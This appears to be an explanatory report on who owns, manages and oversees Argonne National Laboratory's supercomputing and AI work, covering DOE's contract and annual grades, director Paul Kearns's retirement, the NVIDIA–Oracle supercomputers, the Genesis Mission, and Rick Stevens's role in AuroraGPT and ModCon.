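# Leadership of Argonne National Laboratory's computing and AI programs

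## How Argonne is owned, managed and supervised

Argonne National Laboratory is a US Department of Energy (DOE) research center in Lemont, Illinois, outside Chicago. It grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and its scientists now work on nuclear reactors, batteries, X-ray science, medicine, supercomputing and artificial intelligence. About 3,800 people work there, in 21 research divisions, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. In 2025 the laboratory gave researchers access to Aurora, one of the world's first exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second.

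The federal government owns the laboratory and pays for most of its work. DOE hires UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company wholly owned by the University of Chicago, to run it under a management and operating contract. The laboratory's director, its scientists and the engineers who keep Aurora running all work for the company. This type of contract is older than DOE. The Army's engineers used it in the Manhattan Project to recruit leading scientists, and Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations.

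### From DOE down to a division

DOE pays for Argonne chiefly through its Office of Science, which is responsible for ten national laboratories. Argonne's operating budget is above $1 billion a year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE extends Univ. of Chicago contract at Argonne National Lab* (2026). The Office of Science provided $652.6 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Funding by Appropriation by Site*. About 35% of that, $226.0 million, came from one program, Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which funds supercomputers and computing research. In the fiscal year 2026 budget, the president proposed cutting Argonne's Office of Science money by a tenth while slightly raising the computing program's part, to $233.1 million. How much computing Argonne does therefore depends first on people in Washington, including Hal Finkel, who is listed as the computing program's acting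 head on an April 2026 chart from the DOE Office of Science (2026).

DOE also has staff at the laboratory. Whitney Begner-Romozzi manages the Argonne Site Office, whose engineers oversee the nuclear facilities on the campus, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Organization*. In July 2026, DOE's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) listed Jennifer Stricker as the contracting officer, who acts for the government on the terms of the contract.

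The company, UChicago Argonne, LLC, is below DOE in the hierarchy, and the laboratory director, Paul Kearns, who will retire in March 2027, is below the company. Argonne National Laboratory's *Organizational Chart* (2023) lists Kearns as both laboratory director and president of the company. Two deputies help him, one for science and technology and one for operations. At the next level, associate laboratory directors each run a directorate, which is a group of research divisions, and the division directors report to them.

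Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Resources* lists five research directorates. Most of the computing and AI work is in the Computing, Environment and Life Sciences (CELS) directorate, whose divisions include Mathematics and Computer Science, Data Science and Learning, Computational Science, Biosciences, and Environmental Science. Rick Stevens is the associate laboratory director for CELS. Michael Papka directs one of its divisions, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which operates Aurora. The 2023 chart also lists him as Stevens's deputy.

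The ALCF is both a division and a user facility, which is a research installation that DOE funds and opens to outside scientists, usually by competitive proposal. Argonne's six user facilities, which include a very bright X-ray source and a center for nanoscale materials, together serve nearly 8,000 researchers a year.

### The two boards

UChicago Argonne, LLC has a Board of Directors and a larger Board of Governors. In October 2026 the Board of Directors had three members, all officers of the university, according to UChicago Argonne, LLC's *Leadership*. Paul Alivisatos, the university's president, is the chair. Kimberly Sawyer is the company's chief executive and the university's chief executive for national laboratories. Robert Hochman is general counsel of both the company and the university. The company itself is very small, with six people listed in its *Contacts*, including Sawyer.

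The Board of Governors had 23 members in September 2026, according to UChicago Argonne, LLC. Five hold posts at the University of Chicago. Northwestern University and the University of Illinois, which backed the company's original bid, have two seats each. The others include the heads of Vanderbilt and Boston universities, a former congressman (Fred Upton), a lawyer, a museum president, and retired executives from Lockheed Martin and the utility company PSEG. Kearns is also a member of the board, which oversees him. Under the by-laws as the company described them in 2009, the laboratory director and the presidents of the three universities automatically have seats.

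The governors' nominating committee recommends new members, and the president of the University of Chicago appoints them. The university described this procedure, with three-year terms, when Eric Isaacs was laboratory director and again under his successor, Peter Littlewood, in *Eight members join Argonne board of governors*. If this procedure still holds, Alivisatos appoints the governors and chairs both their board and the company's Board of Directors. That would make the governors a weak check on the university.

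The governors give the laboratory's managers "guidance, oversight, direction, and advice," according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Board of Governors*. They cover scientific and technical issues, long-range objectives, budget and facility plans, personnel, and relations with DOE under the contract. It is unclear whether "direction" includes a power to decide, since neither Argonne's description nor the company's mentions any matter on which a vote of the governors binds management. When it awarded the contract, the Department of Energy (2006) described the governors as reporting to the company, which places them below the Board of Directors. The governors have had a firmer role in auditing. On an Argonne National Laboratory chart from Littlewood's time, the chief audit executive reports directly to the company's chief executive and the governors' Audit Committee, rather than to the laboratory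 director.

None of the 23 governors has a title in computing or AI. Mung Chiang, the president of Northwestern, has the closest training, as an electrical engineer known for research on communication networks. Wolfgang Marquardt used to chair the board of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center with large supercomputers. Melody Spradlin retired from KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, but her job there was workplace services. The governors can press Argonne's managers on cost, risk and organization, but they probably have to rely on what the managers tell them about the technical choices in an AI program.

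### The contract and its 2026 renewal

The University of Chicago ran Argonne in its own name until DOE opened the contract to competition in 2006. The university formed the LLC to bid, and DOE announced the award on July 31, for a term starting October 1. The competition was formally full and open, but DOE received only one offer, according to the federal spending database USAspending. By August 2026, the government had committed about $17.5 billion under the contract.

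The contract's original term was five years. DOE could add up to 15 more, a few at a time, as a reward for good performance, and the company earned all 15, extending the contract to September 30, 2026. On July 14, 2026, DOE announced a five-year renewal starting October 1.

DOE renewed the contract without competition. The DOE Office of Science's current *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* table keeps the 2006 contract number and lists a "Non-competitive 5-year extension" to September 30, 2031, although the university called it a "new five-year contract". DOE's stated policy is to prefer open competition but to allow noncompetitive extensions case by case where they are justified. Officials are supposed to weigh how well the contractor has performed, whether competition would bring lower costs or better work, how disruptive a change would be, and whether serious rivals would bid. They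 may have considered the single offer in 2006 when judging whether rivals would bid. The Secretary of Energy makes the final decision.

Argonne's case is ordinary among the ten laboratories. The contractors at Ames and Lawrence Berkeley also earned their full 15 years and then received a five-year extension without competition, and DOE has never opened the contracts at SLAC or Pacific Northwest to competition since they began in the 1960s. But it did hold a competition in 2024 for the contract at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Argonne, and another in 2026 for Jefferson Lab in Virginia. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards New Contract* (2026) announced a new contractor for Jefferson Lab. An older edition of the Office of Science table shows that the previous contractors at those two laboratories could stay until 2024 at the latest, about two years short of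 the full 20, whereas Argonne's contractor never fell short in that way.

DOE reimburses the company for the costs of running the laboratory and also pays it a fee. In 2006 DOE capped the fee at $5.3 million a year for the first ten years. In return, the university and its partners promised to put $15.5 million into the laboratory over the first five years, mainly for joint appointments and scientific institutes, so the fee was never a large source of profit.

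DOE can also change a laboratory's obligations during a contract term. In July 2026 it added a clause to Fermilab's contract about funding under the Genesis Mission, its national program to speed up science with AI. The clause's wording covers every national laboratory that wins such an award (Fermilab, 2026), so Argonne's teams presumably work under the same terms when they receive Genesis funding.

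### Key personnel and the choice of a director

DOE can block some management appointments at Argonne, although it does not make them. Its laboratory contracts list "key personnel", the people or posts that DOE considers essential to the work. A contractor must notify the contracting officer in advance, justify the change, propose any substitute and obtain written approval before it removes, replaces or reassigns anyone on the list. This requirement comes from clause 952.215-70 of DOE's acquisition regulation, which appears at the head of Fermilab's *Key Personnel*. A contractor may remove a manager immediately over competence or conduct if it notifies the contracting officer before or at the same time. DOE and the contractor can revise the list by agreement.

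In a chart from May 2009, Argonne National Laboratory marked ten people as key personnel under its contract, including the laboratory director, the chief operations officer, the chief financial officer and three associate laboratory directors. One of the three was Stevens, who headed the computing directorate. Pete Beckman, who headed the Leadership Computing Facility, was not marked. So in 2009 the company needed DOE's approval to replace Stevens, but the key personnel clause did not require approval to replace Beckman.

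That may have changed since. Key personnel lists differ considerably between laboratories. An old one, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Key Personnel*, includes the associate director for computing, while Fermilab's list from early 2026 has five posts and no associate director. It is much safer to assume that a list includes the laboratory director. The DOE Office of Science's *Key Personnel* (2023), a form for bids to run Fermilab, required a director, a chief operating officer and a chief research officer, and let the bidder propose others.

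Under these rules, Argonne's director works for the company, so the company and the university behind it run the search and make the choice. The governors can advise, since personnel is among their subjects. DOE's contracting officer then has to approve the new director in writing. DOE can refuse a candidate but cannot install its own. A contractor would still be unwise to propose someone the department's leaders had not already accepted, because those leaders grade it every year. The approval rule applied to Alivisatos himself when he directed Lawrence Berkeley, where he was listed first among the University of California's *Key Personnel*. He and the company now have to follow it in appointing Kearns's successor.

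### DOE's annual grades

Every year the Office of Science grades the contractor at each of its ten laboratories on eight goals. At the start of the year, DOE writes a plan listing the goals and a few specific results it wants, and attaches the plan to the contract. After the year ends, the organizations that pay for research at the laboratory score the three scientific goals, and DOE weights their scores by how much each spent there. The site office scores the four operational goals. The leaders of the Office of Science decide the remaining grade, for leadership, after hearing from both groups. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. A B+ (3.1 to 3.4) means the contractor met expectations, which the office says it deliberately sets very high.

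The DOE Office of Science's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* contains the latest published grades, for the year ending September 30, 2025. The table shows them alongside the grades from the office's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2024 Report Card*.

| Goal | Who scores it | FY 2024 | FY 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission accomplishment (quality and productivity of research) | Funders | A | A |
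| Construction and operation of research facilities | Funders | A- | A- |
| Science and technology project management | Funders | A- | A- |
| Contractor leadership and stewardship | Office of Science leaders | A- | B+ |
| Environment, safety and health | Site office | B | B+ |
| Business systems | Site office | B+ | A- |
| Facilities maintenance and infrastructure | Site office | B+ | A- |
| Security and emergency management | Site office | B+ | A- |

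Argonne kept its A for science, and leadership was its only grade to fall. Brookhaven, the DOE Office of Science laboratory on Long Island, received an A- for science and a B for leadership in the same year, according to the office's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card*.

The A for science is some evidence that DOE is content with Argonne's computing. The computing program supplies about a third of the laboratory's Office of Science money, so its rating counts heavily toward that grade, and a very poor rating would probably have shown. But the grade covers everything from nuclear physics to AI, so nobody can work out a score for AI alone from it. The funders also judge delivery against goals that DOE chose, so a laboratory could still earn an A for efficiently carrying out a mistaken AI strategy.

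The fall in the leadership grade is also hard to connect with computing. WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026) describes four faults found in the full evaluation: a drop in research output, a contaminated accelerator that stood idle all year, incidents with reactive chemicals, and errors in labeling radioactive waste. None of them concerned supercomputers or AI, and the article does not link any of them to the leadership grade.

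For fiscal year 2025 the company earned 94% of its available fee, or $6 million, which implies a full fee of about $6.4 million and a loss of around $400,000. Worse grades can cost a contractor more. Fermilab's contractor had three grades of C or C+ in 2024 and lost about $1 million in fee, according to WTTW News' *Federal Report Card Scores Show Positive Trend for Argonne and Fermilab Contractors* (2025). A year later it had no grade below B and earned 91% of its available fee, about $3.5 million.

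These sums are small beside a budget of more than $1 billion, and the contract has always been the larger incentive. Until 2026, good grades could earn UChicago Argonne, LLC extra years on the contract. The extension does not offer extra years, so grades now matter mainly for 2031, when DOE must again decide whether to extend the contract or put it out to bid.

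## The laboratory director: Paul Kearns and the search for his successor

Four people have directed Argonne since UChicago Argonne, LLC took over the contract in October 2006. Robert Rosner, an astrophysicist, was already director and left in 2009. Eric Isaacs succeeded him, and Peter Littlewood followed in 2014. Paul Kearns became interim director in January 2017, when Littlewood stepped down for a faculty position at the University of Chicago. That November the university made Kearns the laboratory's 14th director, according to the university's *Paul K. Kearns appointed director of Argonne National Laboratory*.

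Kearns is a biologist by training who has spent more than 30 years managing laboratories. He has a doctorate from Purdue University in bionucleonics, which deals with radioactive materials in biology. Between 1995 and 2005 he worked at two other DOE laboratories, Pacific Northwest and the Idaho laboratory, the second of which he directed. After five years at Battelle, an organization that runs laboratories for the government, he came to Argonne in 2010 as chief operations officer. In that job he oversaw more than 900 people in finance, human resources, safety and facilities, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Paul K. Kearns*. He has also served two terms as chair of the council of DOE's laboratory directors.

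As director, Kearns sets the laboratory's strategy and policies. He presumably relies on Rick Stevens and the computing staff to choose computer designs, since nothing in his career suggests that he does so himself. When the university appointed him, it expected him to lead Argonne to exascale computing by 2021, upgrade the laboratory's X-ray source and start new work in materials science and chemistry. It did not list AI among its priorities. Researchers got access to Aurora in 2025, four years after the exascale target.

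### The partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle

The clearest AI decision of Kearns's tenure was the plan to build two AI supercomputers at Argonne, which the laboratory announced on October 28, 2025 with DOE, the chip designer NVIDIA and the software and cloud company Oracle. The larger one, Solstice, is to have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, chips for training and running AI models. DOE said it would be the largest AI supercomputer in its laboratories. Equinox, a tenth of the size, is to come first.

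Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt system, roughly the average demand of 160,000 American homes. It puts the combined speed of the two machines at up to 2,200 billion billion calculations a second. That figure measures the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, so it is not comparable with Aurora's exascale rating, which measures high-precision arithmetic.

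Argonne announced three smaller machines on the same day. The table lists all five, with details from Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* and the delivery date NVIDIA gave for Equinox.

| System | Companies | Blackwell GPUs | Purpose | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | NVIDIA, Oracle | 100,000 | Training and running large AI models for science | None given |
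| Equinox | NVIDIA, Oracle | 10,000 | The same, on a smaller scale | First half of 2026 |
| Minerva | NVIDIA, World Wide Technology | Not given | Running trained models | None given |
| Janus | NVIDIA, HPE | Not given | Training people in AI and supercomputing | None given |
| Tara | NVIDIA | Not given | Running trained models alongside conventional supercomputing | None given |

It is still unclear who is paying for Solstice and Equinox. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) presents the deal as an example of a new model, with "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". DOE did not say how much each side would invest or who would own the machines. Marshall (2025) reported the next day, in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, that DOE had given no cost and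 had not responded to a request for comment. DOE's partnership with the chip maker AMD does have a published value of $1 billion for two machines, according to Roach (2026) in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*.

The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood also found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would stand and what exactly it was for. He guesses that Oracle is installing Equinox in the Leadership Computing Facility's data center as a "dedicated region", a product in which Oracle sets up and runs part of its cloud on a customer's premises. DOE said construction would begin at that facility, which supports his guess about the location. If he is right about the rest, Oracle may own Equinox even though it is in a government laboratory.

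Access is only slightly clearer. DOE promised the new computing power to scientists from Argonne and across the country, and Oracle agreed to provide other AI computers for DOE's researchers immediately, before either machine was ready. But "shared computing power" implies that the companies will keep some of the capacity for themselves, and DOE has not said how much. If outside scientists got only a tenth of a machine's time, it would be closer to a commercial data center on federal land than to a user facility in the usual sense.

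In his statement, Kearns said that Argonne was working with the two companies "to prepare thousands of researchers" for the systems, and that the systems would connect to facilities such as the Advanced Photon Source, the laboratory's X-ray source. He did not discuss the terms of the deal.

DOE probably decided the main points of the arrangement. In its announcement, it called the arrangement "DOE's new model" and tied it to two of President Trump's executive orders, on faster permits for data centers and on removing barriers to American AI. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called it "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships". As far as the announcements show, Argonne's part was to provide the site, the users and the scientific instruments. Kearns may have lobbied for the machines or bargained over them, but neither announcement describes his role in the negotiations. The three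 smaller systems look more like the laboratory's own choice, because Argonne said it was deploying them through an existing partnership with its suppliers and DOE left them out of its announcement.

Equinox appears to be late. NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026, although DOE and Argonne committed only to 2026. In November 2026, the AMD-built Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) called Lux the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission to go live. That would mean Equinox was not yet running on November 20, if Amir counts it as a Genesis machine. DOE and Argonne do not seem to have announced the opening of either Equinox or Solstice, though DOE never gave a date for Solstice.

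### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, a few weeks after the NVIDIA and Oracle announcement. DOE leads the mission, which is meant to use AI to double the productivity of science within a decade. Its director is Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM.

Through the Genesis Mission, DOE strongly influences which AI projects the laboratories pursue. It publishes a list of national challenges in areas such as energy, nuclear science, national security and health, and pays teams that propose to work on them. It is also connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets into what the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) calls the American Science and Security Platform. DOE had described Solstice and Equinox similarly, as machines that would connect to its instruments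 and data. A laboratory director can encourage staff to apply for Genesis money and can offer machines to the platform, but DOE chooses the challenges and the winners.

By July 22, 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. In October the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each, and the number of projects in the first year reached 297. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley as leaders of one project each among the 12, and MIT, Harvard and a fusion company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, as leaders of others. Argonne therefore competes for this money with universities and companies as well as other laboratories.

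Argonne's main contribution to Genesis is its equipment. Few laboratories have both an exascale computer and an X-ray source as bright as the Advanced Photon Source, and Genesis is meant to combine these two kinds of facility. *Paul Kearns to Retire as Director of Argonne National Laboratory* (Camden, 2026) credits Kearns with making Argonne a key contributor to the mission, but an article about his retirement is weak evidence of how Argonne compares with other laboratories. It is also unclear how much Genesis money Argonne has won.

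Reports in 2026 said that Gil's office was diverting funds from other research to the Genesis Mission. Gil rejected those reports in an interview with the American Institute of Physics, published on November 20 as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Three days later, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Gil had been asking Congress for additional money for months.

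These positions are consistent, since new money from Congress would let Genesis grow without taking funds from other programs. But Congress may not provide that money. On the day of the $5 billion announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total shrinks while Genesis grows, other research will lose funding, even if DOE officials don't call it diversion.

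Argonne's computing programs could gain funding while its other sciences lose it. The president's 2026 budget request, written before Genesis existed, already favored computing, and more Genesis spending would increase that imbalance. The laboratory director has to manage the effects, as the person responsible for both the computing directorate and the chemists, physicists and biologists whose budgets may shrink.

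### Kearns's retirement and the search

Argonne announced on July 27, 2026 that Kearns would retire on March 31, 2027. DOE had announced 13 days earlier that it was renewing UChicago Argonne, LLC's contract to run the laboratory, so the company knew it would still be running Argonne when it began to look for a new director. The company is leading an international search, and no interim director was named when the retirement was announced.

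The last two searches with a public account both led to the appointment of someone who already worked at Argonne. Isaacs was a deputy director when the university chose him in March 2009 after a national search. Steven Chu, then the energy secretary, met him and the university's president in Washington the day before the announcement and supported his candidacy, according to *Eric Isaacs named director of Argonne National Laboratory*. In 2017 Isaacs, by then an executive vice president of the university, chaired the panel that advised on the appointment of Kearns. That process took most of the year, while Kearns served as interim director.

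The 2025 search for a new director of Fermilab is a better guide to the present search because it involved many of the same people. Kearns chaired the search committee. Paul Alivisatos, the University of Chicago's president, chairs the boards of both UChicago Argonne, LLC, and Fermi Forward Discovery Group (FermiForward), the company that runs Fermilab. One difference that could matter is that the university owns Argonne's contractor outright, while FermiForward has other partners, including an association of research universities.

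Lia Merminga resigned as director of Fermilab in January 2025, soon after FermiForward took over the contract, and the company said it was starting a search immediately, according to WTTW News' *Fermilab Director Resigns Following Announcement of New Management Contractor*. Young-Kee Kim, a physicist at the University of Chicago, served as interim director. FermiForward's *2025 director search message* (2025) named Kearns as chair of the search committee and Mark Thomson, the incoming head of the European physics laboratory CERN, as vice-chair. The company planned a committee of about 15 people, including Fermilab staff, and invited confidential nominations through a website.

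The company published the full list of members and a job description in May. Fermilab (2025) told its staff in July that the committee had since met DOE representatives, Fermilab's senior scientists and managers, and the physicists who use its experiments. The committee also hired a search firm, Opus Partners, to help find candidates. By August it was interviewing them, and it kept their names secret throughout. It finished its work in October and FermiForward's board took over, according to another Fermilab update. On December 15 Alivisatos announced the choice of Norbert Holtkamp, a former deputy director of the SLAC laboratory in California, who started on January 12, 2026, according to Fermilab's *Norbert Holtkamp appointed director of Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory* (2025).

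The committee's job was therefore to find and interview candidates, while the final choice belonged to a board chaired by Alivisatos. The committee consulted DOE representatives before the interviews, and Fermilab's job advertisement described the department as a partner in inviting applications. Together with Chu's meeting with Isaacs, this suggests that DOE officials make their views known long before they have to give formal approval, so they are very unlikely to refuse at that stage.

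Nobody appears to have announced a search committee, a candidate or an appointment for Argonne by late November 2026. The University of Chicago's *Announcements*, a list of messages from its leaders, includes the July notice about Kearns but nothing later about his successor as of its latest entry, on November 3. This is good evidence that the university had not yet announced a new director, since the list includes Holtkamp's appointment. It is much weaker evidence about a committee, since the list omits the formation of Fermilab's committee, which FermiForward announced itself.

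The schedule is tight. Argonne has eight months between the retirement notice and Kearns's last day. The Fermilab search took about eight months from the naming of Kearns as chair to the announcement of Holtkamp, who started four weeks later. If Argonne's search began in July and runs at the same speed, the company will choose a director at about the time Kearns leaves. If it began later, Argonne will probably need an interim director in April 2027. The obvious candidates for that role are the two deputies, Sean Jones for science and technology and Raeanna Sharp-Geiger for operations. Sharp-Geiger is also chief operations officer, the job Kearns held when he became interim director in 2017.

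## Rick Stevens and the computing directorate

Rick Stevens has headed Argonne's computing directorate under all four laboratory directors since UChicago Argonne, LLC took over the contract. If he stays, Kearns's successor will be his fifth. Unlike Kearns, he is a computer scientist who still runs research projects, and he has argued for a national AI program since well before the Genesis Mission.

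### What the directorate contains

CELS's biologists and environmental scientists study subjects from proteins to the global climate, according to Argonne National Laboratory, while its computing staff work on applied mathematics, data science and simulation. In 2008 CELS had four divisions: Biosciences, Environmental Science, Mathematics and Computer Science, and the ALCF. Argonne added the other two, Computational Science and Data Science and Learning, in 2017.

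Michael Papka heads the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. The University of Illinois Chicago lists Valerie Taylor as an Argonne division director. It doesn't name her division, which is very likely Mathematics and Computer Science. Ian Foster was the first head of the Data Science and Learning division.

Argonne does not seem to publish a budget or a headcount for CELS. DOE's computing program gave the laboratory $226 million in fiscal year 2025, and most of it presumably went to the directorate, so the figure is a rough guide to the directorate's computing budget. The biology and environmental divisions draw on other programs. DOE pays for particular projects and facilities, so Stevens probably has little freedom to move money between them.

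Stevens has more control over people. On Argonne's September 2025 chart of the ALCF, the facility's managers for human resources, safety and finance belong to services shared across the directorate. Some of the scientists who work on its supercomputer applications come from the three other computing divisions. When two divisions want the same specialists, he is the lowest-ranking executive with authority over both.

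### Stevens's career

Stevens joined Argonne in 1982. He directed the Mathematics and Computer Science Division and was acting associate laboratory director for an older grouping, Physical, Biological and Computing Sciences. Outside the laboratory, he was chief architect of the National Computational Science Alliance from 1997 to 2001, and from 2000 to 2004 he directed TeraGrid, a National Science Foundation project that linked supercomputers at several sites.

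Stevens was associate laboratory director for CELS by May 2008, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Rick Stevens* (2008). Argonne's biographies of him do not give his start date. Argonne's *Rick L Stevens* still listed him in the role in August 2026, and nobody appears to have announced a change since then. Both biographies also list him as a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago.

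Stevens's research mostly combines computing and biology. He leads a database of bacteria and viruses for infectious disease researchers, a project that compares AI models for cancer research, and another on how low doses of radiation cause cancer. He also heads the laboratory's AI for Science initiative, according to UChicago News' *Rick L. Stevens*.

### From town halls to the Senate

In the four years to September 2023, Stevens and colleagues from other DOE laboratories organized seven "town hall" meetings on what AI could do for science, energy and national security. The meetings drew more than 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 DOE laboratories, over 30 universities and dozens of companies, and led to a report in May 2023, *AI for Science, Energy and Security*. DOE then turned the ideas into a proposal to Congress, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and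 Technology (FASST). Stevens presented the results of the meetings, and David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, presented the FASST proposal to senators.

Both men appeared before the Senate energy committee on September 7, 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), Stevens said that the United States had to lead the world in AI for science and national security, and that this would take "an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project", but he did not name a sum. He proposed a joint initiative of DOE's science, nuclear weapons and energy programs, in partnership with universities and companies. It would pool the laboratories' data, use their exascale computers, fund research on AI safety, and develop chips within ten years that do 100 times as much work per watt. In his spoken statement, he said that some might call the goal "a super-intelligence for science", according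 to Rev's *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*.

The main danger he described was that a small group working in secret could use powerful AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber weapon. He also warned about competition from other countries, especially China. When Joe Manchin, the committee's chairman, asked how to "put that cat back in the box", Stevens said it was impossible. He expected everyone to have a very powerful AI assistant within a few years, so governments would have to get better at detecting and limiting harm.

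Stevens told the senators that the first of two problems researchers had to solve was testing. People were evaluating models by hand, but more than 1,000 language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. He wanted the laboratories to use supercomputers and other AI systems to test models automatically, for example to establish that a model could not help someone start a pandemic. DOE would do this as a "trusted neutral party", including for other organizations' models, and would offer its methods to regulators.

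The second was alignment, or making a model behave reliably in line with human values. "We don't know how to do it," he said, including companies, laboratories and universities in the "we." He wanted the national program to fund basic research on the problem.

### AuroraGPT

AuroraGPT is Argonne's attempt to build language models for science on its own supercomputers. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes it as a pilot for the kind of general scientific model that the AI for Science meetings had called for. Stevens is the principal investigator on its award of supercomputer time, and Foster is co-investigator. According to the project's presentation, Stevens leads planning, in a group that includes Foster and Papka, and Rinku Gupta is project manager. Eight working groups do the technical work.

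The team planned a series of models ranging from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them are usually more capable and more expensive. The training text would include scientific papers and structured scientific data as well as ordinary web pages, books and code. The team also hoped to learn where existing models fell short on difficult scientific tasks and whether extra scientific data would help.

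By May 2025 the team had trained AuroraGPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) presented the results at a workshop for Aurora's users. The researchers started from the design of Meta's Llama 3, changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora's chips, and fixed instabilities that appeared in early runs. They also cut one step in preparing the data from about an hour to two minutes, according to the facility's case study, *AuroraGPT*.

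In June 2026, *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) reported that the ALCF was offering AuroraGPT to DOE researchers alongside dozens of open models, including ones from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Argonne does not appear to have announced a model anywhere near 400 billion parameters. The AuroraGPT project has taught Argonne's staff how to train language models on Aurora, which is valuable, but there is little sign that it has produced a model scientists would choose over the free alternatives.

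A different group at Argonne has had more striking results with AERIS, a specialized model that predicts the behavior of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans. Its developers, who include Väinö Hatanpää and Eugene Ku, consider their method a blueprint for large AI models in other sciences, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AERIS Earth systems model pushes AI for science to new heights*. No company is likely to build such a model for every branch of science, so this may be a better use of a public supercomputer than another general language model.

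### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

Stevens is also a founding member of the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of laboratories, universities and companies interested in very large AI models for science. He gave the opening keynote at its 2025 conference in San Jose, which drew 350 people, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025).

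Stevens told the audience that the first open model with a trillion parameters, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just arrived. AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025) quotes him calling it a milestone for the Trillion Parameter Consortium, whose members had imagined a few years earlier that open models for science would one day reach that size. A single company got there before the international consortium, which has been useful as a place to compare methods but does not seem to have trained a trillion-parameter model of its own.

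### What became of the 2023 proposals

FASST did not become the national program, but the Genesis Mission has many of the same aims. The organizers of a February 2026 talk, *Decoding the Genesis Mission*, introduced Stevens as "a key architect" of the mission, and he has called himself one of its leaders. Hosts tend to praise their speakers, but Stevens also has a large formal role. He directs the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the Argonne-led part of Genesis that builds AI models and prepares data for them, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*.

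The Department of Energy's *ModCon* slides (2026) describe the roles in ModCon, which brings together all 17 of the department's laboratories with companies and universities. Argonne staff lead seven of the sixteen early teams, which have been building models for subjects such as fusion, the power grid and particle accelerators. Stevens's deputy, Court Corley, is from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Many of the other leaders also work at laboratories run by other contractors, so Stevens presumably has to persuade them, whereas he could give instructions to staff at Argonne.

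In August 2026 DOE took a step away from one of Stevens's main ideas. In 2023 he had expected the laboratories to be "a primary developer" of AI models for science, but a company, Arcee AI, is developing Genesis-Science-1, the first of DOE's new open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). Arcee is finding the computers, training the model and releasing it, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The laboratories supply scientific data, set typical research tasks and check the results. Argonne hosts the website where universities, companies and laboratories apply to contribute.

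| Proposal in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national AI program under DOE | Adopted as the Genesis Mission, in place of FASST |
| Partnerships with companies | Adopted, with NVIDIA, Oracle, AMD, Arcee and others |
| Shared data and computing across the laboratories | Under way as the American Science Cloud, which Oak Ridge leads |
| Laboratories as a primary developer of science models | Partly replaced: laboratories build specialized models, while Arcee trains the first general one |
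| Research on AI safety | Adopted in some form: ModCon has a team for AI security and safety |
| DOE as a neutral tester of other organizations' models | Not among ModCon's published tasks |

The last two rows matter most for the risks Stevens raised. Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley leads ModCon's evaluation team, and Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest leads its security and safety team. Both teams support the models and AI tools that Genesis itself produces, which is a much narrower job than testing the thousand or more models in public circulation. The slides do not list either team's staffing or budget.

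### Agents and very capable AI

Since 2025 Stevens has talked less about training models and more about what scientists could do with them. In his San Jose keynote he asked what one researcher could achieve with 1,000 AI agents, each with the equivalent of an IQ of 140. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software and other tools. He estimated that giving a scientist an assistant that works about 100 times faster than a person would take two to four GPUs. DOE has about 40,000 scientists and engineers, so equipping all of them would take 80,000 to 160,000 GPUs, compared with the 100,000 planned for Solstice.

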